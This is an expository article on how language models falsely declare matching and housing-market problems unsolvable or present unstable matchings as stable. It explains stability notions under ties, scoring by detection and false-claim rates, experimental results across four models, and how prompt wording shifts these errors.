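# Language models that falsely claim no solution exists, or that an unstable answer is stable

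## What counts as a false claim that no solution exists, or that an answer is stable?

A constrained problem asks for an arrangement that meets several requirements at once, such as a timetable without clashes, a plan that reaches its goal, or an assignment of trainee doctors to hospitals that no doctor and hospital would want to undo. Some of these problems have no solution. A language model makes a false infeasibility claim when it says that no solution exists but there is one. It makes a false stability claim when it presents an answer as stable, meaning that no participants have both the wish and the power to upset it, but some of them do.

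Whether either claim is false depends on the instance, which is one concrete problem with all its data filled in. An instance is feasible if a solution of the requested kind exists and infeasible otherwise. Feasibility depends on the kind of solution requested, so the same data can be feasible under one requirement and infeasible under a slightly stricter one.

The fullest evidence comes from two studies that used matching markets as a test bed, *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (Hosseini, Khanna and Singh, 2025) and *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026). Matching markets suit this purpose because known algorithms can determine in polynomial time whether a solution exists or an answer is stable. This means the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, so a computer can check a model's claim quickly even on large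 instances.

### "I found none", "I cannot tell", "none exists"

A model that fails to give a requested solution may say one of three things, which make different claims. "I found none" means that the model's search came up empty, even if the search was brief, and a better search may still succeed. "I cannot tell" means that information is missing. For example, if Anna's list of favourite dishes leaves out sushi, nobody can work out where she ranks it, and more computing will not help. "None exists" means that all the data are there and no possible solution meets the requirement.

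Hosseini and colleagues (2026) call missing information *epistemic indeterminacy* and the non-existence of a solution *structural indeterminacy*, and they test the two with separate sets of questions. A tie in someone's preferences does not by itself count as missing information. An agent who lists two firms as equally good has stated a complete preference, and there is a definite answer to whether a solution exists given that preference.

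Only an answer of "none exists" can be a false infeasibility claim. Recognising that answer requires a convention, since a model's whole reply may be an empty pair of braces. By default, the prompts in the 2026 paper include an empty-answer permission, a sentence telling the model to return an empty answer if no solution exists. Under that instruction, empty braces mean "none exists", even if the model gave up. A reply that runs out of time is scored as wrong but doesn't count as a claim. In runs without the permission, the scoring rule is looser and counts any reply to an infeasible instance as correct unless it is a timeout or a valid one-to-one allocation. This rightly accepts a plain-language statement that no solution exists, but read literally, it also accepts an invalid allocation that gives one agent two partners.

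### Matching markets and the guarantee of 1962

A two-sided matching market has two groups of *n* agents, such as workers and firms. In the standard version, every agent ranks everyone in the other group. A matching pairs each agent with at most one agent from the other group. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair, meaning two agents who are not matched to each other but would both prefer to be.

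*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) introduced stability using colleges and applicants, then an imaginary village of men and women. Stability is a weaker condition than it may seem. One example has three men and three women, and each man's first choice ranks him last. Three of the six possible complete matchings are stable. One gives every man his first choice and every woman her last, one does the reverse, and one gives everyone their second choice. The first is stable even though every woman gets her last choice, because no man has any reason to leave.

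Does a stable matching always exist? Gale and Shapley proved that it does when all preferences are strict, meaning free of ties, by giving a procedure that finds one. It now goes by the name of deferred acceptance:

1. Every agent on the proposing side proposes to its favourite on the other side.
2. Every agent who receives proposals keeps the best one provisionally and rejects the rest.
3. Every rejected agent proposes to the next name on its list, and the receivers again keep only the best offer they hold.
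4. When nobody has a rejection left to act on, the provisional pairs become final.

To see why the result is stable, suppose John prefers Mary to his wife. Then he proposed to Mary in an earlier round, and she turned him down for someone she liked better. She only leaves a partner for one she prefers, so she also prefers her final partner to John, and John and Mary do not block the matching. The procedure needs at most *n*² − 2*n* + 2 rounds, which is 82 for ten agents a side and 2,402 for fifty.

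With strict, complete preference lists, a stable matching always exists, so a model that answers "no stable matching exists" has made a false claim whatever the lists contain. These markets therefore cannot be used to test whether a model can recognise infeasibility.

The guarantee depends on the market having two sides. Gale and Shapley also describe four boys, here named Al, Bo, Cy and Dan, who must split into two pairs of roommates. Al likes Bo best, Bo likes Cy best, Cy likes Al best, and all three put Dan last. There are only three ways to pair them. If Al rooms with Dan, Al and Cy block. If Bo rooms with Dan, Al and Bo block. If Cy rooms with Dan, Bo and Cy block. These three checks prove that no stable pairing exists.

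### How ties split stability into three

Gale and Shapley ruled out ties "for convenience", but real markets often have them. Irving, Manlove and Scott (2008), in *The Stable Marriage Problem with Master Preference Lists*, point out that a large hospital can't be expected to rank all of its many applicants in strict order. They also cite the scheme that allocated junior doctors to posts in the United Kingdom, which ranked applicants by a numerical score. In 2006–07, with 6,000 foundation posts and 19,000 specialty posts to fill, this ranking inevitably contained many sizeable ties.

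When ties are possible, "would both rather be matched" can mean three things. Irving and colleagues define them and give the running times, which describe how the number of steps grows with *n*.

| Notion | Two agents block the matching when | Does such a matching always exist? | Steps to find one or report that there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly stable | both would strictly gain | Yes | order of *n*² |
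| Strongly stable | neither would lose and at least one would strictly gain | No | order of *n*³ |
| Super stable | neither would lose | No | order of *n*² |

Each definition in the table counts more pairs as blocking pairs than the one above it, so fewer matchings are stable. Every super stable matching is therefore strongly stable, and every strongly stable matching is weakly stable. A weakly stable matching always exists, and breaking ties arbitrarily and then running deferred acceptance finds one. Any two agents who would both strictly gain by matching with each other under the tied lists would also both gain under the strict lists, and deferred acceptance leaves no such pair.

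Under super stability, two people can block a matching even if neither gains from it. The reason for this rule is that a matching is super stable exactly when it stays stable however the ties are broken, so it would survive any preferences that people later express between options they had tied. *Super-stability in the Student-Project Allocation Problem with Ties* (2018) proves this equivalence for the assignment of students to projects. In one-to-one markets, if two agents could switch to each other without loss, breaking their ties in each other's favour makes them an ordinary blocking pair. Conversely, if a pair blocks after the ties are broken in some way, neither agent would have lost by switching before they were broken.

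### Two tiny markets

If there are two agents on each side, A1 and A2 facing B1 and B2, and all four are indifferent between their two possible partners, no super-stable matching exists. In the matching A1–B1, A2–B2, A1 and B2 block in the super-stable sense because they are not together and neither would lose by switching to the other. In the only other complete matching, A1–B2, A2–B1, A1 and B1 block for the same reason. Any matching that leaves somebody single leaves at least one agent single on each side, and those two block because they would rather have each other. Both complete matchings are still weakly and strongly stable, since nobody could strictly gain by switching partners.

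Now suppose two of the four lists change, so that A1 strictly prefers B1 to B2 and B1 strictly prefers A1 to A2, while A2 and B2 stay indifferent. Neither unmatched pair blocks the matching A1–B1, A2–B2, because A1 would be worse off with B2 and B1 would be worse off with A2. The matching is therefore super stable, and the answer "none exists", which was correct for the original lists, is now false.

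Irving's algorithm for super stability, a relative of deferred acceptance, tells the two markets apart without trying out matchings. Each A-agent proposes to everyone tied at the top of its list. Each B-agent who gets a proposal strikes off everybody she likes strictly less than the proposer. If a B-agent holds several proposals that she ranks equally, she drops them all and strikes those names off too. The process repeats until every agent holds exactly one partner or some list is empty. In the market where everyone is indifferent, B1 and B2 each hold two tied proposals and strike off both names, which empties the lists, so the algorithm reports that no solution exists. In the altered market, B1 strikes off A2 as soon as A1 proposes. A2 still has B2, so the algorithm stops with A1–B1 and A2–B2. The algorithm only removes pairs that could not appear in any super stable matching, so an empty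 list proves that no such matching exists.

A strongly stable matching can also fail to exist in a market just as small. Suppose A1 and A2 both strictly prefer B1 to B2, while B1 and B2 are each indifferent between A1 and A2. Whichever of A1 and A2 is not matched with B1 would strictly gain by moving to her, and she would lose nothing. Neither complete matching is therefore strongly stable, though both are weakly stable.

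In the 2026 paper, Hosseini and colleagues built instances that have no super stable matching but do have a strongly stable one, to test whether models confuse the two notions. A model that presents a strongly stable matching as super stable in these instances has made a false stability claim, even though its answer would have been correct if the task had required only strong stability.

### The strict core of a housing market

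In a second type of market, the housing market that Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described in 1974, each agent owns one house and ranks all the houses, and a solution redistributes them. An allocation is in the weak core if no group of any size could make every member strictly better off by taking back its own houses and trading them among its members. It is in the strict core if no group could use such a trade to make at least one member better off and none worse off. The weak core always contains at least one allocation, but the strict core may be empty. Hosseini and colleagues note that a polynomial-time method finds an allocation in the strict core whenever one exists.

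The strict core can be empty with only three owners. Suppose Ann and Carl both want Ben's house most, while Ben likes Ann's and Carl's houses equally and prefers either to his own. In any allocation, Ann or Carl goes without Ben's house. That person can trade their own house for Ben's, which leaves them better off and gives Ben one of his two favourites. A trade of this kind rules out each of the six possible allocations, so the strict core is empty.

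As in the matching markets with ties, the objection is that an indifferent party has no reason to refuse. If preferences are strict, this problem disappears and the strict core contains exactly one allocation.

### What the two claims have in common

Both are claims that something does not exist. "There is no stable matching" means that every possible matching is unstable, and "this matching is stable" means that it has no blocking pair. One counterexample therefore refutes either claim, but establishing either requires checking every case or finding a proof that covers them all.

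With *n* agents on each side, there are *n*² ways to pick one agent from each. Since *n* of those pairs are already together, a stability claim has to hold for the other *n*(*n* − 1), any of which might block. The markets in the 2025 paper have 10, 20 and 50 agents a side, which makes 90, 380 and 2,450 pairs to check. Sometimes a short argument can replace these checks. In Gale and Shapley's village, all three men have their first choice, so none of them would join a blocking pair and the six checks are unnecessary. Usually no such argument is available, and the checker has to compare ranks pair by pair.

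An infeasibility claim covers far more cases, because it means that every complete matching has a blocking pair. There are 3,628,800 complete matchings with ten agents a side and about 2.7 × 10³² with thirty. Beyond small sizes, nobody proves such a claim by enumeration. The proof needs a structural argument, such as the one in Irving's algorithm. An argument that other people can check is a certificate, which the discussion of remedies covers further.

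A false claim that no solution exists is also harder to refute than a false claim of stability. To refute a stability claim, one names two agents and checks that each ranks the other above their current partner. To refute an infeasibility claim, one has to produce a matching and show that it is stable, which again means checking all *n*(*n* − 1) pairs. A person given an unstable matching can sometimes spot a blocking pair by eye, but a wrong "none exists" comes with no matching to inspect, so the person must solve the problem to check it.

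A model can falsely claim that a matching is stable without using the word "stable". If it is asked for a stable matching and returns a matching without comment, it has presented that matching as stable. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) sorted such answers into stable ones, unstable ones, partial ones that leave agents unmatched, and invalid ones that give some agent several partners. Invalid answers are not matchings, so they are neither stable nor unstable. False stability claims are mainly among the unstable answers, which look complete and well formed.

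Chen, Skowron and Sorge (2019) observe in *Matchings under Preferences* that stability in the classic sense has no degrees, and they propose measures that allow for degrees. The 2025 paper likewise reports an instability rate, the share of agents who belong to at least one blocking pair. In a market with fifty agents on each side, a matching with a single blocking pair has an instability rate of 2%, because 2 of the 100 agents belong to that pair. The claim that this matching is stable is false even though the matching is nearly stable.

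### Scoring the claims

Setting what is true of an instance against what the model says about it gives four cells.

| | Model says that no solution exists | Model offers an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible instance** | False infeasibility claim | Right if the answer passes the check; otherwise wrong, typically a false stability claim |
| **Infeasible instance** | Right | Always wrong; in a matching market, a false stability claim |

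The left-hand column yields two rates. The detection rate is the share of infeasible instances on which the model says that no solution exists. The false-claim rate is the share of feasible instances on which it says the same thing. Timeouts and replies of "I cannot tell" belong in neither column, but they stay in the totals that one divides by. Subtracting gives

discrimination = detection rate − false-claim rate.

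A perfect model answers "none exists" in 100% of the cases where that is true and 0% of the cases where it is false, so its discrimination is 100 percentage points. A model with a discrimination of zero gives that answer equally often in both cases, so the answer is not evidence of whether a solution exists.

The subtraction guards against rewarding a program that ignores the input and always answers "none". This program scores 100% on infeasible instances, but it also answers "none" on every feasible instance, so its discrimination is zero. A program that tosses a coin answers "none" about 50% of the time on both kinds of instance, so its discrimination is also about zero, as is that of a program that never answers "none". Overall accuracy does not reliably identify the always-"none" program because it depends on the mix of instances. The program gets half the answers right on a balanced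 test and 90% on a test where 90% of instances are infeasible, while its discrimination is zero on both.

Some models resemble this baseline. Hosseini and colleagues (2026) report a "default-to-empty bias", in which a model scores high on infeasible instances because it returns the empty answer more or less indiscriminately. They could detect this because they tested 30 feasible and 30 infeasible instances for each solution concept at each size. As an invented example, suppose a model answers "none" on 27 of the infeasible instances and 24 of the feasible ones. Its detection rate is 90%, its false-claim rate is 80%, and its discrimination is 10 points. Of its 51 claims that no solution exists, 24 are false.

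For feasible instances, the 2026 paper reports the share of replies that were neither a timeout nor a valid one-to-one allocation. That share includes garbled allocations as well as empty answers, so it is an upper limit on the false-claim rate.

Discrimination also doesn't measure whether a model's matchings are stable. A model could score 100 points by saying "none" on exactly the infeasible instances, even if it answered every feasible one with an unstable matching. The share of feasible instances that a model solves therefore has to be reported alongside the other two rates.

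## How often do models declare a solvable problem unsolvable?

In the 2026 experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, the share of solvable instances that a model declared unsolvable ranged from none to nearly all, depending on the model, the requirement and the size of the market. When GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four models tested, looked for super stable matchings in markets with 10 agents on each side, it wrongly answered that none existed at most 1 time in 30. With 30 agents on each side, it did so up to 28 times in 30.

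### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose three requirements that only some instances can meet: the strict core in housing markets, and strong and super stability in two-sided matching markets. For each requirement, they collected 30 feasible and 30 infeasible instances at each of two sizes, *n* = 10 and *n* = 30, where *n* is the number of owners in a housing market or of agents on each side of a matching market. Four models answered all 360 instances: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published.

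A program generated each instance by drawing every agent's ranking at random, with all orders equally likely. It then went down each list and tied each entry to the next with a fixed probability, 0.3 in the housing markets and 0.2 in the matching markets. On average, a matching-market list of ten entries contains 1.8 such ties, and a list of thirty contains 5.8. Polynomial-time algorithms determined which instances had a solution, and the researchers kept drawing until they had enough solvable and unsolvable ones. Their code agreed with a brute-force solver on all 1,800 small random instances used to check it, with *n* up to 5.

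The prompt contained the preferences, a one-sentence definition of the requirement, and permission to give an empty answer. Each model had one attempt per instance, with no worked examples or tools. GPT-5.2 ran at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 30,000 output tokens (word fragments) and twenty minutes. The figures below all come from prompts that included the permission, and removing it changes them considerably.

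### The two rates side by side

Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false-claim rate, in percent of 30 instances.

| Requirement | *n* | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict core | 10 | 80 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Strict core | 30 | 0 / 0 | – / 3 | 0 / 3 | 13 / 17 |
| Strongly stable | 10 | 63 / 3 | 70 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 87 / 67 |
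| Strongly stable | 30 | 57 / 40 | 7 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 97 / 97 |
| Super stable | 10 | 67 / 3 | 73 / 60 | 7 / 13 | 87 / 80 |
| Super stable | 30 | 97 / 93 | 40 / 20 | 53 / 43 | 97 / 100 |

The dash marks a rate omitted here. For GPT-5.2 on super stability at *n* = 10, the paper's results table gives a detection rate of 65%, which is impossible with 30 replies. The paper's analysis of the same replies gives 20 out of 30, so the entry here is 67%.

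The next table shows discrimination in percentage points. These values are calculated from the underlying counts, so some differ by a point from values calculated from the rounded rates. Parentheses show the percentage of feasible instances that the model solved.

| Requirement | *n* | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict core | 10 | 80 (100) | 3 (17) | 0 (0) | 0 (3) |
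| Strict core | 30 | 0 (10) | – (0) | −3 (0) | −3 (0) |
| Strongly stable | 10 | 60 (97) | 60 (70) | 0 (0) | 20 (23) |
| Strongly stable | 30 | 17 (23) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Super stable | 10 | 63 (87) | 13 (23) | −7 (0) | 7 (3) |
| Super stable | 30 | 3 (0) | 20 (0) | 10 (0) | −3 (0) |

The false-claim rates also count garbled matchings, so they are upper limits, and the discrimination figures are lower limits. For GPT-5.2, garbled matchings probably make little difference. At *n* = 30, it also had to write out thirty assignments for each strict-core instance, and it gave no invalid replies on the 30 feasible ones. On the infeasible super stability instances, where only an empty answer counts as correct, it gave an empty answer 29 times out of 30. Given these results and lists of the same length, it probably did not garble most of its 28 invalid replies on the feasible super stability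 instances. The same reasoning applies to gpt-oss-120b in the matching markets, but it is weaker for Claude and Gemini, which gave empty answers less often.

A model can have a discrimination of zero because it never answers "none" or because it almost always does. Claude never returned "none" for strong stability. On all 60 feasible instances it returned a complete matching that was not strongly stable, which counts as 60 false stability claims. At *n* = 30, gpt-oss-120b showed the default-to-empty bias. It returned "none" on 29 of the 30 infeasible instances and an invalid reply, presumably also "none", on 29 of the 30 feasible ones.

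A model with that bias can still score well on overall accuracy. Over the 240 instances on strong and super stability, a program that always answered "none" would get 120 right. The open model gpt-oss-120b, which mostly answers "none", got 118 right and Gemini got 85, although Gemini solved 28 of the feasible instances and gpt-oss-120b only 8.

### From ten agents to thirty

As markets grow, GPT-5.2 more often claims that no super-stable solution exists, whether or not one does. The rate of this claim rises from 67% to 97% on infeasible instances, where it is correct, and from 3% to as much as 93% on feasible instances, where it is false. Hosseini and colleagues suggest at one point that larger markets contain more constraints, which makes contradictions easier to spot. The rise on feasible instances counts against this explanation, because those instances contain no contradictions.

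When asked about super stability, GPT-5.2 answered "none" up to 21 times at *n* = 10, and at most one of those answers was false. At *n* = 30 it answered "none" up to 57 times in 60, and up to 28 of those answers were false. Its answers therefore distinguished solvable markets from unsolvable ones fairly well at *n* = 10 but hardly at all at *n* = 30.

The paper also says that every impossibility argument GPT-5.2 gave on the infeasible instances was correct, and for strong stability it concludes that "whenever the model commits to it, the conclusion is right". The researchers selected those instances for having no solution, so any argument that ends in "no solution exists" has a true conclusion there. The remark therefore doesn't show that the steps were valid, or that the model would avoid similar arguments where a solution exists. Its replies to the feasible instances at *n* = 30 suggest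 that it would often make such arguments anyway.

Timeouts count as errors, which affects the figures for the small markets. At *n* = 10, GPT-5.2 ran out of time on 9 of the 30 infeasible super stability instances and on 3 of the feasible ones. When it answered, it detected infeasibility in 20 of 21 infeasible instances and wrongly claimed it in at most 1 of 27 feasible ones. Without the timeouts, its discrimination is about 92 points at *n* = 10 and zero at *n* = 30, a steeper drop than the table shows.

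How much of this could be chance? Thirty instances per cell leave a wide margin. A Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from few trials, runs from

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*m*) / (1 + *z*²/*m*)

by this much in each direction:

*z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + *z*²/4*m*²) / (1 + *z*²/*m*),

where *p* is the observed share, *m* the number of trials and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the 28 invalid replies in 30, this gives 88% plus or minus 10, or roughly 79% to 98%. Combining the intervals for the two rates by Newcombe's method, a standard one for differences, puts GPT-5.2's discrimination on super stability between 41 and 78 points at *n* = 10, and between −11 and 18 at *n* = 30. The two ranges are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop.

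Small differences between cells are much less reliable. At *n* = 30, Gemini's discrimination figure of 20 points on super stability has a range of −3 to 41, and GPT-5.2's 17 points on strong stability has a range of −8 to 39. None of the eleven discrimination figures at that size is clearly above zero by this measure. Four results at *n* = 10 are: GPT-5.2's on all three requirements and Gemini's on strong stability.

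These ranges account for the choice of instances, but not for the possibility that a model might answer the same instance differently on another attempt, since each model gave only one reply per instance. To test this, the researchers reran 40 of the small instances on Claude and gpt-oss-120b at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and they report essentially no change. But they give gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on this subset as 3%, which is hard to reconcile with their main results, where it answered 61 of the 180 small instances (34%) correctly. The check may have used a different mix of instances or a different scoring rule, so I would not rely on it heavily.

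On strict-core problems, GPT-5.2 stopped answering "none" as markets grew, whereas on another kind of problem it began to answer "none" too often. At *n* = 10 it detected 24 of the 30 infeasible strict-core instances and never called a feasible one infeasible. At *n* = 30 it returned an allocation for all 60 instances, feasible or not, and only 3 of those allocations were in the strict core.

As the markets grew, Gemini's false claims that no super-stable matching existed fell from up to 60% of feasible instances to up to 20%. The share it solved also fell, from 23% to zero, as it switched to returning matchings that it falsely claimed were super stable.

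### Does perceived difficulty explain the pattern?

The models rarely answered "none" for the strict core, except for GPT-5.2 in the small markets, where all 24 of its "none" answers were correct. All but Claude often answered "none" for strong stability, and in most cases the models gave that answer more often for super stability. Hosseini and colleagues infer that a problem's perceived difficulty makes models more likely to declare it unsolvable.

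The comparison between strong and super stability supports them. Both requirements concern the same kind of market with the same density of ties, but the models did worse on super stability. At *n* = 10, Gemini solved 70% of the feasible instances for strong stability and 23% for super stability, while its false-claim rate rose from 10% to 60%. At *n* = 30, GPT-5.2's share of solved instances fell from 23% to zero, and its false-claim rate rose from 40% to 93%.

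GPT-5.2 also probably stopped searching early on the larger markets and returned the empty answer. It ran out of time on 9 infeasible super stability instances at *n* = 10 but on none at *n* = 30, where a thorough search should have taken longer. The output limit or the medium effort setting may have contributed to its stopping early.

However, actual difficulty does not predict the false-claim rate across all three requirements. At *n* = 10, gpt-oss-120b solved one of 30 strict-core instances and one of 30 super stability instances, but its false-claim rate was zero for the strict core and up to 80% for super stability. Gemini solved fewer strict-core instances than super stability instances at that size, yet made no false claims about the strict core. Claude solved no instances for any requirement, and its false-claim rate ranged from zero to 43%.

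The experiment has no separate measure of how hard an instance looked to a model, such as a rating given before the attempt. A problem may be hard without looking hard, so the explanation could still be right, but without such a measure, "perceived difficulty" is close to another name for the tendency to say "none". Gemini's falling false-claim rate is also a problem for the explanation, since the larger markets should have looked harder.

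#### Some procedures always end with an answer

Another explanation is that the models used procedures that finish in different ways. The best-known method for housing markets is Top Trading Cycles:

1. Every owner points to the owner of their favourite remaining house, possibly themselves, with some rule for breaking ties.
2. Following the arrows must eventually lead back to someone already visited, which closes a cycle.
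3. Everyone in the cycle takes the house they pointed to and leaves the market.
4. The remaining owners repeat the process until nobody is left.

This procedure always produces an allocation, so it can never report that no solution exists. *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences* (2025) proves that the allocation is always in the weak core, however the ties are broken. But the strict core can be empty, as in the earlier example with three owners, where Ann and Carl both want Ben's house and Ben likes theirs equally. If the tie-breaking rule makes Ben point to Ann, those two trade and Carl keeps his own house, so the procedure still returns an allocation. *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2021) describes an extension by Quint and Wako that does find strict-core allocations, but a model that runs only the familiar version will never report that the strict core is empty.

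Irving's algorithm for super stability reports that no solution exists as soon as any agent's list is empty. A model that deletes one pair too many can therefore wrongly conclude that there is no solution, and in a market with thirty agents a side it has 900 pairs to track. For strong stability, by contrast, GPT-5.2 usually started from deferred acceptance, which gives it a matching to repair and return. Its reported reasoning fits this explanation, but the researchers analysed these strategies in detail only for GPT-5.2.

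This explanation accounts for the gap between the strict core and the other two requirements better than difficulty does. But the gap is weak evidence for any theory about the requirements themselves, because the strict core also applies to a different kind of market, where only one side has preferences and ties are more common.

#### "None" is usually true in random markets

Because solutions are rare, the models may also have guessed that none existed. Super stability rules out more matchings than strong stability does, and the definition in the prompt included the warning that "even indifference on both sides can block". A model could infer from this alone that a super stable matching is unlikely to exist.

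That inference is sound in random markets. *Super-stability in the Student-Project Allocation Problem with Ties* reports that super stable matchings were "very elusive" among 100 students when each entry on a list had a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 of being tied to the next. The matching markets in the 2026 experiment used 0.2. Even with a tie probability of 0.005, the share of instances with a super stable matching fell as the number of students rose from 100 to 1,000. Assigning students to projects is more complicated than one-to-one matching, so the exact frequencies do not carry over.

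In *On random stable matchings*, Pittel (2019) proves a similar result for one-to-one markets. In his model, each agent has several random rankings and prefers one option to another only if all the rankings agree. With three rankings per agent on both sides, the expected number of strongly stable matchings is at most about *n* to the power −*n*/2, and that of super stable matchings at most about *n* to the power −2*n*. Both bounds shrink extremely fast as *n* grows, the second much faster. These agents leave far more pairs of options unordered than a list with occasional ties does, so the fact that the bounds shrink matters more here than how fast they do.

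A model that guesses "none" because solutions are rare would do so more often for super stability than for strong stability, and more often in larger markets. GPT-5.2 and Claude did both in at least part of the experiment, but a model that gives up on hard problems would too. On unfiltered random markets, the guess would usually be right. The experiment used equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable instances, so the guess was wrong on half of them. The researchers don't report how many markets they discarded to reach that balance, which would show how often the guess is right on unfiltered markets.

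Testing models on markets with ties on only one side could distinguish the two explanations. In the student-project study, about 75% of instances with 1,000 students still had a super stable matching when only the lecturers' lists contained ties. If a model says "none" because it thinks solutions are rare, and it knows they are common in these markets, it should seldom say "none" here, whereas a model that gives up on large problems should say it often. The same test would also be useful with preferences that resemble those in real markets, where many people tend to want the same few options. Hosseini and colleagues do not expect structured preferences to change their findings, but they have not tested any.

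I think the choice of procedure probably explains much of the silence about the strict core, but I can't separate the effects of difficulty and rarity in the matching markets. None of the three explains why Gemini said "none" less often as the markets grew.

### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all four. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the matching experiment on models from mid or late 2026, so it is unknown whether the collapse still occurs with thirty agents on each side, occurs only in larger markets, or no longer occurs.

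The closest recent evidence comes from engineering. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs contradictory problems with consistent twins and counts a rejected twin as a false alarm. The models tested include Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic. Some of their errors were the opposite of a false alarm, because they answered a problem that had no solution. In one impossible problem, Opus 5 reported a bending moment of 126 kilonewton-metres, based on a load factor that the structure could not reach. The study has only nine consistent twins, so even a model that rejected none of them could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 30%, by the Wilson interval.

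*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on beams and spinning disks, with loads and speeds set at known percentages above or below the point of failure. When asked only whether a design was feasible, Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design and no feasible ones. Their discrimination on those designs was therefore 100 points, though the size of the test and the form of the question both matter. The task also takes a shorter calculation than matching, and long calculations seem to have hurt the older models most. An engineer can decide whether a beam will collapse by calculating one limit and comparing the load with it, but deciding whether a super stable matching exists with thirty agents on each side takes a long chain of deletions, in which one slip can change the answer.

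## How does the wording of the request change what models claim?

Hosseini and colleagues also ran the same 360 instances without telling models that they could give an empty answer, and some models stopped claiming that no solution exists. With that permission in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered "none" on 21 of the 30 instances with ten agents on each side that had no strongly stable matching. Without it, Gemini returned a matching for all 30.

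Gemini solved 90% of the feasible instances, up from 70%. That gain of six instances could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, which treats the two runs as separate samples, gives a p-value of about 0.10), but the fall from 21 to zero is too large to be explained that way.

### One error turns into the other

On small instances that had a super stable matching, removing the sentence that allowed Gemini to answer "none" mostly replaced false claims of infeasibility with false claims of stability. With the sentence, Gemini solved 7 of the 30 instances, wrongly answered "none" on up to 18, and returned a matching that was not super stable on 5. Without it, Gemini solved 10 and returned a matching that was not super stable on the other 20.

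The table shows how all four models responded without the permission. The first number in each cell is the percentage of infeasible instances on which the model neither timed out nor gave a valid one-to-one allocation. The second is the same percentage for feasible instances, and the number in parentheses is the percentage of feasible instances that the model solved. Each percentage is out of 30 instances.

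| Requirement | *n* | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict core | 10 | 20 / 0 (77) | 0 / 0 (17) | 0 / 0 (10) | 0 / 0 (3) |
| Strict core | 30 | 0 / 0 (7) | 0 / 0 (3) | 0 / 0 (0) | 0 / 0 (0) |
| Strongly stable | 10 | 73 / 0 (90) | 0 / 0 (90) | 0 / 0 (7) | 63 / 20 (37) |
| Strongly stable | 30 | 30 / 0 (40) | 7 / 7 (0) | 0 / 0 (0) | 23 / 27 (0) |
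| Super stable | 10 | 50 / 0 (80) | 0 / 0 (33) | 0 / 0 (0) | 87 / 67 (10) |
| Super stable | 30 | 83 / 70 (3) | 0 / 0 (0) | 0 / 0 (0) | 100 / 100 (0) |

The left-hand figures are not detection rates, because the looser scoring rule for prompts without the permission gives a garbled matching the same credit as a proof that no solution exists. Under this rule, gpt-oss-120b scores 100% on the large infeasible instances for super stability, but it also returned no valid matching for any of the feasible ones.

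Under the looser rule, 77 of GPT-5.2's 180 replies to infeasible instances get credit. But in a separate analysis of the model's reasoning, Hosseini and colleagues found none of the 180 explicitly stating that no solution exists. They do not describe what the 77 replies contained. Another language model labelled the final claims for that analysis and may have missed some statements.

In the small matching markets, GPT-5.2's behaviour depended on whether a solution existed, even if its replies never stated this, so the 77 replies were not random failures. It gave replies of this kind on 37 of the 60 infeasible instances and on none of the 60 feasible ones. Nearly all its other replies to the infeasible instances were timeouts. In the large markets for super stability, the difference almost disappeared, with 25 such replies on infeasible instances and 21 on feasible ones.

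Deleting the permission did not always help on feasible instances. GPT-5.2 solved all 30 small strict-core instances with the permission but only 23 without it. On the other seven, it returned allocations outside the strict core. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01 by the same test). A reminder that a solution may not exist might lead the model to check its allocation before returning it, but the experiment does not test that.

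Permission to answer "none exists" gives the model an acceptable format for that answer, which the prompt otherwise lacks because it asks for a partner for every agent. It also suggests that some instances may have no solution. Testing prompts that make only one of these changes would show which one matters.

### What happens when a prompt warns the model?

Hosseini and colleagues tested stronger warnings on questions that sometimes lack the information needed to answer them, in which case the correct reply is "I cannot tell". Suppose Anna ranks four dishes in the order pizza, sushi, ramen, salad. Would she prefer pizza and ramen or sushi and salad? She would prefer pizza and ramen, because she ranks pizza above sushi and ramen above salad. Would she prefer pizza and salad or sushi and ramen? Her ranking does not provide enough information to tell. The models almost always answered questions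 like the second anyway, by choosing the pair with the best single dish.

The researchers tried four ways of correcting this: a multiple-choice format with the option "not enough information", a general caution that preferences may not determine an answer, a specific caution that named the kind of problem, and a set of worked examples ending in "cannot be determined". Each cell gives the percentage of correct replies to the 30 answerable questions, then to the 30 unanswerable ones.

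| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Multiple choice | 97 / 0 | 83 / 37 |
| General caution | 43 / 80 | 73 / 63 |
| Specific caution | 73 / 27 | 27 / 93 |
| Worked examples | 93 / 10 | 97 / 83 |

The general caution made GPT-5.2 recognise 80% of the unanswerable questions, but the model then answered only 43% of the answerable ones correctly. Gemini reacted in much the same way. The share of unanswerable questions it recognised rose from 0% to 93%, while the share of answerable ones it got right fell from 100% to 47%. The specific caution had its largest effect on gpt-oss-120b, which lost almost three quarters of its correct answers.

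Worked examples helped gpt-oss-120b most, but the benefit did not carry over to a different kind of question. On questions about items that a person had never ranked, worked examples of the same kind raised correct replies from zero to between 83% and 97% for Claude, Gemini and gpt-oss-120b. All three scored zero when the examples were about pairs of dishes instead. GPT-5.2 gained little from either set.

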